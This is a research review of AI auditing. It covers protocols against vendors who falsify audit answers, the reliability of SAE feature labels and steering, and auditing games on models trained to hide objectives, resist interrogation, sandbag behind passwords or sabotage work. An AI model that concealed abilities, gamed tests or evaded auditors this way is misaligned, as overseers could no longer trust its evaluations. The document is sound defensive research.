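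An auditor who knows no answers can still use repetition, provided the company lies less than half the time. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, replace each question with many similar ones and take the most common reply. The number of repeats is

$$R = \left\lceil \frac{2}{(1-2\beta)^2} \ln \frac{2N}{\delta} \right\rceil$$

where *N* is the number of original questions and δ is the failure rate the auditor accepts. The quantity β is the chance that a single reply misleads, either because it is false or because the similar question has a different true answer. With 100 questions and a failure rate of 5%, the auditor needs 26 repeats of each if β is 0.1 and 415 if it is 0.4. In one test on US data about reoffending, a company that could falsify answers with probability 0.4 raised the estimation error only from 0.019 to 0.021.

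The limit on lying applies to each question separately, whatever the company has learned so far. This rules out the most obvious strategy, which is to recognise the questions that matter and lie on all of them. If a company did this, researchers who relied on the majority vote would be very confident in a false answer.

### Hiding the questions

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent the company from recognising an auditor's questions. Its motivating example is a Reuters report that Meta reran Japanese regulators' ad searches and deleted the scam ads the regulators would have found.

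They begin with the cost of lying when the company knows the questions. Changing one answer alters one group's rate, so it moves the gap by at most 1/*n*<sub>min</sub>, where *n*<sub>min</sub> is the size of the smaller group in the audit. If the true gap is *d* and the regulator tolerates ε, the company has to change at least this many answers:

$$m \ge \left\lceil (|d| - \varepsilon)\, n_{\min} \right\rceil$$

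In an audit of 400 people, 200 in each group, each false answer can move the gap between the groups by 0.005, so two false answers can hide an excess of 0.01.

To catch them, the auditor includes a few check questions whose true answers they already know, perhaps from asking through the company's ordinary public service. With *k* check questions among *n*, the chance of catching at least one lie is

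$$P = 1 - \left(1 - q\,\frac{m}{n}\right)^{k}$$

where *q* is the chance that the company fails to recognise a check question. With five check questions and *q* = 0.8, two lies in 400 give a detection rate of 2%.

The proposed protocol has four steps:

1. The company and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate inputs, say 2,000.
2. The company runs its classifier on all of them, stores the answers in a table, and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest that prevents it from altering the table later.
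3. The auditor picks 400 inputs at random and fetches their answers by private information retrieval, a way to read a database entry without its owner learning which one.
4. The auditor calculates the gap on those 400 and compares it with the tolerance.

For each lookup, the auditor encrypts a list that has a 1 at the position they want and 0s everywhere else. The company multiplies its table by the encrypted list without decrypting anything, and the auditor decrypts the result. On a one-gigabyte table, this took about 0.12 seconds.

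The company can no longer adjust just the 400 answers that count. It has to reduce the gap across all 2,000, and by more than the excess, because a random sample may look worse than the whole set. Godinot and colleagues prove that the company can pass with probability at least 1 − δ by changing this many answers:

$$m = \left\lceil \left(|d| - \varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}\right) N_{\min} \right\rceil$$

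Here *d* is the gap across all the candidates, and *N*<sub>min</sub> is the size of the smaller group of candidates, 1,000 if the groups are equal. For a 95% chance of passing, the square root is about 0.209. Adding the excess of 0.01 gives 0.219, or 220 false answers. That is 11% of the table, and the same five check questions now catch the company 37% of the time.

The improvement from 2% to 37% makes the protocol look better than it is, because the theorem gives a number of changes that is sufficient for the company, and far fewer may be enough. A standard normal approximation, which is not in the paper, suggests that about 84 would be enough if half of each group receives positive decisions. A company that accepts an even chance of passing needs only 10.

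| Audit and strategy | False answers | Share of answers | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known questions | 2 of 400 | 0.5% | 2% |
| Hidden questions, number in the theorem | 220 of 2,000 | 11% | 37% |
| Hidden questions, 95% chance of passing by the normal approximation | 84 of 2,000 | 4.2% | 16% |
| Hidden questions, even chance of passing | 10 of 2,000 | 0.5% | 2% |

A larger set of candidates forces the company to tell more lies, but it does not raise the chance of detection, which depends on the share of lies in the set. Ten lies in 2,000 are the same share as two in 400. The only gain from a larger set comes from the safety margin that the company needs against an unlucky sample.

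The example also requires a very lenient regulator. The company has to bring the gap to 0.209 below the tolerance, and a gap cannot be less than zero, so the tolerance must exceed about 0.21. The largest gap in the paper's own experiments was 0.164, between racial groups in the reoffending data, and a regulator with that tolerance would have passed it even if the company had answered honestly.

Those experiments covered seven combinations of dataset and protected attribute, with a simulated company that wanted to hide half of its gap. Hiding the questions roughly doubled the detection rate. With 50 check questions, the rate rose from 68% to 90% for race in the reoffending data, but only from 1.5% to 2.8% for language in a set of social media posts, where the smaller group made up 8% of the candidates. The doubling is largely a result of the setup, because the safety margin was larger than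 the tolerance in all seven cases. The company therefore erased its entire gap instead of half, which took twice the share of false answers.

The protocol reliably stops a company from tailoring its answers to a particular sample. The company can still falsify the whole table, as Godinot and colleagues acknowledge, and a pass means little if the candidate inputs differ from those the system receives in ordinary use.

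### From classifiers to features and steering

None of these papers deals with reported features or steered outputs, so what follows is an inference from their proofs.

The impossibility result for a single explanation applies fully here, and the researcher is, if anything, worse off than the nightclub guest, who can at least check that their shoes are white. A researcher who receives "deception: 0" for a passage cannot independently observe the activation, and many other values would fit the passage and the model's reply equally well. A single steered output can't be verified either, because a vendor could make a model talk about bridges by adding a hidden instruction to the prompt, without editing the activations.

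The guarantee that an inconsistent pair exists does not carry over to reports of feature strength. The proof requires mutually exclusive decisions and explanations that hold as general rules. A feature's strength on one passage implies nothing about its strength on another, so two reports rarely contradict each other. A vendor can lie about an awkward feature by always reporting zero, without ever contradicting itself.

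Researchers can still run a narrower test by comparing two prompts with the same opening words. In models like Llama 3, the activations at each token depend only on the text up to that point, so the feature values for those words should match, apart from small rounding differences. This test could catch a vendor who invents values to suit each reply, but not one who applies a fixed filter or consistently reads the wrong model. Steering offers an even weaker check. With random sampling switched off, a strength of zero should reproduce the unsteered reply, but this is true of any direction, so the check can't reveal a mislabelled one.

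*Pando* (2026), a study of whether interpretability tools work on models that don't explain themselves, contains a theorem that suggests another test. If a signal from inside a model carries no information about the model's next output beyond what the transcript already holds, it cannot improve the best possible prediction of that output. Feature values that a vendor made up from the transcript alone would carry no such information, so researchers could check for them by predicting replies with and without the reported features. Even if the features improved the predictions, they could still be fake, because the vendor could run the model first and then make up values to match its reply.

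The negative result about flexible models applies at least as strongly here. A vendor's software can override individual replies without any retraining, so correct readings on a thousand passages do not logically constrain the reading for the next one.

An auditor's prior knowledge is much more powerful when the weights are public. In the classifier audits, the auditor had to tolerate honest mistakes, and the company could hide its lies within that tolerance. A feature value, by contrast, has one correct answer for a given set of weights, SAE and text, apart from rounding differences. Keeping the standard secret therefore matters much less, because the vendor can match it only by reporting the true value.

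Researchers can also get the benefit of hidden questions without cryptography. They save every reply, choose a random sample afterwards, and recompute those values from the public files. When the vendor answers, it cannot know which replies they will check, so *q* in the detection formula is effectively 1. If 5% of the values are false, 59 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Ember users with enough hardware could have done this once Goodfire released its SAEs.

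Large effects in steered outputs are somewhat harder to fake, because a vendor would have to change many replies. In Berg and colleagues' pooled test, the rates of consciousness claims under suppression and amplification differed by 0.80. If the true rates had been equal, a vendor would have had to change at least 40 of the 100 replies to produce that gap. But a single error in the steering code could affect all 100. To catch it, researchers would need a few steered runs with known results, which require the weights, the conversion factor and either the random seeds or a setting with no randomness.

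Private information retrieval would work for features in principle, because the method does not depend on what the table contains. A vendor could compute feature values for thousands of agreed passages, commit to them, and let researchers read a selection hidden from the vendor. This suits claims about averages, such as how often a feature fires in two kinds of text. It offers far less protection for a claim about one passage, because the vendor can fake the result by changing one entry. The method fits steering badly, because the table has to be complete in advance and researchers usually choose the next feature and strength after seeing the last result.

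The check questions are the hardest part to reproduce for a closed model. An auditor of a lender can learn a true answer by applying for a loan through the public website, but no public service reveals a true feature value for Claude. Researchers can write passages about the Golden Gate Bridge and expect the corresponding feature to activate. This is a loose standard because a feature can stay inactive when its concept is present, so a vendor could still hide a good deal. Le Merrer and Trédan suggested cryptography as a solution. Since then, *ExpProof* (2025) has introduced proofs that tie an explanation to a committed model, and *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) has introduced spot checks of language model services.

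## Experiments on whether features and steering do what their labels say

Cryptography can at best prove that a number came from the named model and SAE. The feature's label could still be wrong, even if the vendor is honest. Researchers have tested labels and steering on open-weight models, which they can access directly, and their results indicate roughly how much to trust an honest vendor's features.

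### A replication on another model

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, wanted to test Anthropic's claims about Claude 3 Sonnet but had no access to its internals. They instead used Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the feature labels.

Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic results. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" activated on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. They wrote sentences for each of the four levels of relevance in Templeton and colleagues' scoring guide, and the feature's activation rose from each level to the next. When they turned the feature up, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. More abstract features, for regret, conditional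 sentences and list-making, also behaved as their labels described.

Other labels were wrong. A layer-29 feature labelled "references to coffee" fired on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with "casket". A "Morocco" feature fired on "morsel" and "morals". A feature supposedly about climate change was active on 97% of all tokens. One for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not fire on the word "coffee" alone but fired on "cup of poison".

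Labels were also a poor guide to the differences between similar features. Layer 18 has five features about coffee, and Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to match each label. Only two of the five lists activated the matching feature more strongly than the other four, and one would be expected to do so by chance.

Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it had little effect. Changing the steering strength could also change which concept appeared, in unexpected ways. A tennis feature at strength 1 changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer. It took strength 2 to change it to tennis. A feature for the health effects of coffee produced text about coffee at strength 5 and about tea at 6. At 8 the text was still about tea, but its grammar was failing.

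These steering examples are weaker evidence than the bad labels. Ronge and colleagues used one fixed random seed and a temperature of 0.5, which leaves some chance in the choice of words, so a small push in any direction might have turned baseball into soccer. Repeating each setting with many seeds would show whether chance explains the change. Whether a feature fires on "coffin" doesn't depend on this kind of chance. But the researchers looked for failures and did not estimate how common they are. They argue, reasonably, that a few easily found failures should worry anyone who plans to rely on features for safety.

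None of this refutes the original work. Ronge and colleagues rely on a weak form of universality, the idea that models trained on similar tasks and data learn similar features, but the model, the SAE and the labels all differed from the original ones. Anthropic's largest dictionary had about a thousand times as many features for its one layer, and a coarse dictionary may merge concepts that a finer one separates. Templeton and colleagues also chose their showcase features because they were easy to interpret, and warned that they were not representative. Their claim that such features exist held up in the test on Llama, though a claim that labels are reliable throughout a dictionary would not have. Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether that broader claim holds for Claude.

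### What a label score measures

Researchers usually score a label by showing it to a second AI model and asking in which passages the feature fires. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version with up to 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones that do not. The result is an AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which has a simple meaning:

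$$\text{AUROC} = P(\text{score of a random positive} > \text{score of a random negative})$$

Here a positive is a passage where the feature fires, and each passage's score is the second model's confidence that the feature fires there. A tie between a positive and a negative counts as half. Guessing gives an overall result of 0.5, and ranking every positive above every negative gives 1.

This test is easy to pass when the passages are random. The label "references to coffee" would probably score well for the "coff" feature, even though the feature also fires on "coffin", because few random passages mention coffins. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore adds harder negatives, which are passages where the feature does not fire but another feature with a similar direction does.

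Typical feature labels score only moderately well, even on easy tests. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) scored the labels of every feature in two sparse autoencoders for Pythia 160M, a small open-weight model. The labels averaged 0.72 on a detection test where guessing scores about 0.5, and a quarter scored below 0.62.

A high average label score would not show that the features reflect anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on models with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). In many settings, the labels scored about as well as those for trained models, probably because even a random model's activations depend on the words in its input, so an SAE can still find features for particular words.

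Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model but held some parts of the SAE at or near random values. Labels for these baseline SAEs scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and the baselines were just as good for making targeted edits to the model's facts. However, the baseline that came closest on labels still had a lot of room to learn. It let each feature turn up to 37 degrees from its random starting direction, in a 2,304-dimensional space where two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

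Even a feature with an accurate label may be no better than a simpler tool. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino searched Qwen3.6-27B for a feature that separates things the model knows about from things it does not. The best one had an AUROC of 0.814, meaning that it correctly ranks a known item against an unknown one about 81% of the time. A simple probe, a classifier trained directly on activations with labelled examples, reached 0.887.

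Vicentino calls the two scores statistically indistinguishable, and their 95% intervals overlap (0.731 to 0.898 and 0.823 to 0.941). If the errors are independent, the probe's lead of 0.073 has a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.18. The test was therefore too small to show a difference, but it doesn't show that the feature is as good as the probe. The finding better supports universality, since other researchers first saw the same kind of feature in a much smaller Gemma model.

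### Two SAEs from the same data

Paulo and Belrose also trained SAEs on identical data in an identical order, changing only the random starting values. They counted a feature as shared if the other SAE had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Only 42% of features were shared for Pythia 160M, and 30% for a larger SAE trained on Llama 3 8B. SAEs that penalise total feature strength were more stable than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features.

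Some of the unshared features had excellent labels. One, for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, scored 0.87 and had no real counterpart in the second SAE. A vendor that retrains its SAE could therefore lose a good feature by chance.

The features that fail to reappear when an SAE is retrained may matter less than their number suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. The features that almost never reappeared fired rarely and often responded to fragments of words. Removing them harmed the model's predictions far less than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many. As a group, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, but each SAE divided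 it differently. A vendor could train a few extra SAEs and publish how often each feature reappears.

### One steering number, several strengths

The size of a steering push depends on both the number the user enters and the length of the feature's direction. Some SAEs fix every length at 1, but others let lengths vary. Presa and Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, measured 40 features from a Llama Scope SAE and found lengths from 0.87 to 2.14. They call unreported lengths a "silent reproducibility hazard".

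Suppose a researcher steers the shortest and the longest of these features at a strength of 10. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports that activations in the middle of Llama 3.1 8B have a length of about 35.

| Length of direction | Number entered | Length of push | Push as share of activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 10 | 8.7 | 25% |
| 2.14 | 10 | 21.4 | 61% |
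| 0.87 | 11.5 | 10 | 29% |
| 2.14 | 4.7 | 10 | 29% |

With the same setting, one push is 2.5 times as long as the other. The researcher might conclude that the second concept has more influence on the model, when it only received a harder push. Dividing by the length removes the problem:

$$v = \frac{\alpha}{\lVert d \rVert}\, d$$

Here *d* is the feature's direction, *v* is what the software adds to the activation, and α is the length of the push.

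Even the steering strength, α, is hard to compare between models. Presa and Oliveira used values from 8 to 14 in Llama and from 200 to 1,200 in Gemma 2 9B. Activation size is a likelier cause of this gap than the one they mainly cite, different conventions for vector length, because their formula already divides length out. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured average activation lengths of 772 in a smaller Gemma 2 model and 1,577 in Qwen3 1.7B, so a push of 10, which is large in Llama, is tiny in Qwen.

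Ronge and colleagues also used Llama Scope, so unequal lengths may explain a little of the fragility they found. But a factor of 2.5 is too small to explain why one feature worked at a coefficient of 2 and another needed 15, and it cannot explain why a single feature behaves differently at 5 and 6. Their paper also defines steering inconsistently: the coefficient multiplies the feature's current output in the main text, but its direction in the appendix. Taken literally, the main text's version could never increase a feature whose output was zero.

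### Controls for steering

Steering experiments need a control. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), turning up a refusal feature made Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, more resistant to attempts to bypass its safety training but worse at standard tests. Turning up an unrelated philosophy feature also lowered its scores, and led it to credit Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Without this control, the lower scores would have looked like a side effect of making the model safer.

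The choice of control affects how much these experiments can show. *REINS* (2026), a study of refusal, compares setting its chosen features to zero with doing the same to an equal number of random ones. Most features are already at zero on any given token, so zeroing a random group may barely change the activation, which makes it a weak control. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, uses a stronger control by drawing its random features from active ones. The effect of steering grew steadily with strength in 51.8% of cases for the selected features and 46.6% for the controls, a difference of only 5.2 percentage points.

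Random directions are another common control, and they too can be easy to beat. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Llama 3.1 8B using Goodfire's SAE, the one behind the smaller of Ember's two models. While the model answered unrelated requests, such as one for a soup recipe, they steered against a feature for AI capabilities and then equally hard along random directions. Steering against the feature turned 3 of 24 answers into broken text, while the random directions broke none of 120. The sample is small, but the same pattern appeared in Gemma and Qwen. If feature directions generally have stronger effects than random ones, beating a random direction is weak evidence for a feature's label. Other active features, steered equally hard, make a better comparison.

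A label can also describe a feature's effect at one steering strength but not at another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Gemma 2 2B against a feature for the disclaimers that AI models give about themselves. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97% to 61%, as the label would suggest. But the share using a collective "we" rose from 6% to 100%, and the text was still fluent. Counting only disclaimers would have missed this, and experiments that count only claims of consciousness, as Berg and colleagues' did, could miss similar changes.

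The usual checks for broken text can also miss damage. They look for loops and very short answers, and in some settings they flagged nothing even though the variety of words had fallen to about a third of normal.

Vicentino's steering experiment shows how a result can beat its random control and still mislead. Vicentino tried to make Qwen better at judging when to answer and when to decline. Steering one feature had no effect. Setting 200 selected features to zero had an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than zeroing random features, but it did not improve Qwen's judgement. Claude's grading showed that, on questions about things Qwen knew, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and correct ones fell from 8% to none. The remaining replies fell from 30% to 23%, as one would expect if Qwen declined less often and made up more answers.

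### The case for SAEs

Defenders of SAEs reply that critics have often tested badly labelled features at badly chosen steering strengths. They are responding mainly to AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which simpler methods beat SAE steering. In AxBench, an AI judge rates each steered text from 0 to 2 on fluency, following the instruction and including the intended concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

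Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, repeated the test on Gemma 2 9B with better labels. They took the labels from tags that people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and matched each tag to features that fired mainly on posts with that tag. They also chose a separate strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one for all. SAE steering then came close to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, but asking for the topic in the prompt still worked better.

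This is good evidence that some features do what their labels say. The gain came mostly from matching features to text, since skipping the step that screened features for their effect on the model's output made little difference. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept at most 50 feature–tag pairs per site, from SAEs with about 131,000 features. Their result supports a vendor that offers a short list of tested features much more than one that lets users search all of an SAE's features.

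The match between what activates a feature and what it does also appears outside language models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) edited red lights, stop signs and pedestrians into road scenes. The features that responded tended to make the system brake harder when turned up.

Side effects are also partly predictable. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered 300 features in each of four models. Measurements taken before steering, such as how much other features crowd a feature's direction, helped predict which features would have consistent effects and disturb little else. The most useful measurements differed between models, so a vendor would have to repeat this work on its own models. Choosing features well does not guarantee precise control, however. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and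 Functions* (2026) found few features whose effect on the output followed a single stable direction.

### What a vendor has to disclose

To check a steering result, another researcher has to be able to repeat it and to test whether something other than the labelled concept caused it. At a minimum, the vendor must disclose:

- the exact versions of the model and the SAE, the layer, and the feature's index number, since three different features in Llama Scope carry the label "references to coffee"
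- the steering rule, meaning whether the user's number adds to the feature's strength, multiplies it or replaces it, and on which tokens
- the length of the feature's direction after any rescaling, and the typical length of activations at that layer
- who or what wrote the label, how it scored, and which passages served as negatives
- which features are missing from the list, because researchers draw their controls from it

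To run the controls, users also need the interface to let them steer any listed feature by number and see the whole output. The vendor can provide all of this without releasing the model's weights.

Researchers themselves have to supply every feature and steering strength they tried, the random seeds, and the full generated texts. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen published all their generated texts, along with a script that recomputes every number in their paper and stops if one does not match.

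## Experiments on how much more auditors find with deeper access

A vendor that discloses all of this lets researchers check a feature they have already chosen. But auditors usually start with only a model that may have some unknown fault. To learn whether access to internals helps auditors find such faults, several teams have planted faults in models and compared what auditors discover with different tools.

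### The arguments for and against looking inside

The experiments in this section test a claim by Casper and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Their main reason is that an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so queries can reveal failures but can't rule them out. An auditor can easily miss a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. Asking the model why it gave an answer helps little, because its explanation may not match what drove the answer.

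With deeper access, an auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, or train the model further to bring out dormant abilities. Reading activations can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. For example, if no classifier can tell from the activations whether the user claimed to be liberal or conservative, the model is probably not adjusting its answers to suit the user's politics. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have what they call "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

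Much of the evidence on gradients came from image models. Gradient search is harder for language models because text is made of discrete tokens. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using open-weight models, then tried them on the closed ones, so auditors can get some of the benefit of gradient access without seeing the closed model's internals.

Cen and Alur (2024) argue for black-box audits in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. Models with the same training data, training procedure or architecture can behave very differently, so auditors need to query the finished system to learn what it will do. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car. They consider black-box access the minimum that auditors need, though not always enough. For example, it doesn't show what the developers intended.

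Cen and Alur also write that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". That is true only if the provider treats the auditor's queries like everyone else's. They contrast AI systems with staff who make hiring decisions, who could misreport their preferences during an audit. But a provider that recognises the auditor can falsify the system's answers, as the proofs about lying providers assume. Auditors who pose as ordinary users, as some do when they study online platforms, come closest to meeting the condition. Even then, the model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test.

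The argument from the number of inputs is also weaker for small models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained models to predict stroke patients' outcomes from 25 clinical variables and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. GPT-6 Astra could only request predictions, yet it found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. Most of the other problems it reported were too small to count or absent, so each report needed checking. For two neural networks without planted flaws, Liu and Yang also let it use the weights. Its description of each network then explained 95.1% of the variation in the predictions on average, compared with 94.7% from queries alone. A language model accepts far more possible inputs than these networks do, so this result is weak evidence about whether queries are enough to audit one.

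### A model with a hidden objective

In an auditing game, one team trains a model with a secret fault, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game in 2025, for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. It concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe how the team made the faulty model:

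1. The model read synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that recommend films.
2. Training on examples, followed by reinforcement learning, taught it to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so. The team held some biases back to test whether the model would exploit them anyway.
3. A last round of training taught it to resist attempts to draw the secret out.

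One of the 52 biases was a heavy penalty for admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour, so concealment was part of the objective.

Three of the four teams found the objective. Four teams are too few to measure how much any form of access helped, and people cannot repeat the task once they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, therefore gave the same task to AI agents. A single agent solved it 13% of the time. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and a search engine for its training data were key to solving the task.

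This supports Casper and colleagues, but it does not show how much access to the internals contributed alone. That matters because a vendor could give outsiders access to its model's activations but not its training data. The human game also combined the two, because Anthropic had trained the SAE used there on the synthetic documents. An outsider using a vendor's general-purpose SAE would not have that advantage. Bricken and colleagues also tested their agents on the same game they had used to develop them, which may have inflated the success rates.

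Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the faulty model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data. They followed the same three stages but replaced reinforcement learning with a simpler method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. After the last stage of training, an automated interrogator almost never got the model to reveal its secret, even when the interrogator was given the secret in advance. Two other black-box techniques also failed. One makes the model write the user's next message, and the other makes it continue a text that describes the assistant in the third person. On the original model, the first had revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%.

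The researchers then used Goodfire's public SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, the SAE behind Ember. They ranked its features by total strength at the marker that opens the model's turn and examined the top 20. One of these, feature 30277, fired on the synthetic documents and where the model exploited a bias, for instance by adding needless decimal places, recommending a film or urging the user to vote.

This was more than the black-box techniques had produced, but Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues already knew the secret when they recognised the pattern. In the unmodified Llama, the feature fires mostly on chemistry and other technical content, and only sometimes on text about AI. An auditor who relied on a label written for the unmodified model would probably have overlooked it. The researchers didn't run an auditing game and don't know whether the feature would have helped a team. Since they published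 the feature's number and the model is public, anyone with enough hardware can check what they saw.

### Tools that converse and tools that read internals

Sheshadri also led a much larger comparison, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which used 56 faulty versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. These combinations gave four versions for each behaviour.

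The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another AI model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool, or 896 times per tool.

The most successful tools were three black-box techniques for getting past the model's usual persona. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. In text completion, the auditor gives the model raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, the auditor has the model write the user's message. All three worked well only when a second AI model generated and ran a varied set of prompts.

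| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same techniques without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The effect of the five tools that used internals depended on how the model had learned its behaviour. After the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models taught with documents, but made almost no difference for models taught with conversations. After the stronger training, they lowered success by 3.5 percentage points for models taught with documents and by 3.8 points for those taught with conversations.

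The four groups are the same size, so the average effect is close to zero. Steering towards honesty lowers the average because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, which led the agent to pursue false leads. The figures imply that the other four tools gained about 3 points on average, compared with 16 to 22.5 for the best black-box tools.

SAEs did help in individual cases. One planted behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation, which appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. On one version of this model, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with the SAE, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. However, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with prefilling, and in as many with text completion using generated prompts.

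These numbers measure how well an agent built on a fairly small AI model used the tools, and the agent missed some of what they revealed. When it audited a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles. The SAE tool also drew its features from 50 stock prompts, whereas an Ember user could inspect any text. A more capable auditor with a more flexible tool might gain more from internals. Still, *AuditBench* tested internals without access to training data, and the small gains make it more plausible that training data accounted for much of the agents' success in the earlier game.

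Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues had found a similar ranking in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). They trained models to keep one of three secrets: a word, a coded instruction, or the user's gender, which the model used in its advice while denying it knew. A small AI auditor then guessed the secret from a single exchange. When the auditor asked directly, prefilling and user sampling exposed the instruction and the gender more than 90% of the time. Reading internals also improved the guesses, but less. Almost no method worked for the secret word.

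Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the activations may not contain the secret. On ordinary questions, where the secret influenced the answer, SAEs and another tool for reading internals significantly improved guesses about the secret in most settings. Researchers who use a vendor's feature viewer therefore need to choose their own passages, including ones where the suspected behaviour occurs as well as denials.

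The black-box techniques that did best in both studies need more than an ordinary chat window. Cywiński and colleagues describe sampling from a half-written user message as a non-standard form of access. A vendor could offer it, along with prefilling and raw text completion, without exposing any activations. These experiments suggest that such access would help an outsider find hidden behaviour more than a list of features would.

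### Faults that models hide from tests

Black-box methods did much worse in a game about sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during a test. Taylor, Black and colleagues organised the game at the UK AI Security Institute with partners from FAR.AI and Anthropic, and reported it in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). A red team trained five models, two of which performed below their ability on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

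The blue team had to work out which of the five models were sandbagging. It spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and applying probes to the models' activations, and classified one model correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

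Transcripts and prompts failed because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's answers, which made their mistakes look natural. Probes were more useful and indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tests, but they also raised false alarms on harmless models with distracting habits. Training worked best, because a single correct worked example was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance, and this exposed the one the auditors had missed. Training sometimes improved harmless models too, so a jump in performance did not prove that a model had been holding back.

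This is the clearest support for Casper and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning reveals what queries miss. It also shows the limits of interfaces like Ember, which did not let users train the model. But the evidence comes from one blue team, and the red team was trying to fool it. Taylor and colleagues also caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals.

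Behaviour alone can be enough to catch a saboteur that makes no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated tester produced about 2,100 conversations. A human auditor who read a selection of them sorted all five models correctly within the two hours allowed, without using internals. The tester's report and scores exposed only one saboteur. It had nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but averaging across conversations obscured that evidence.

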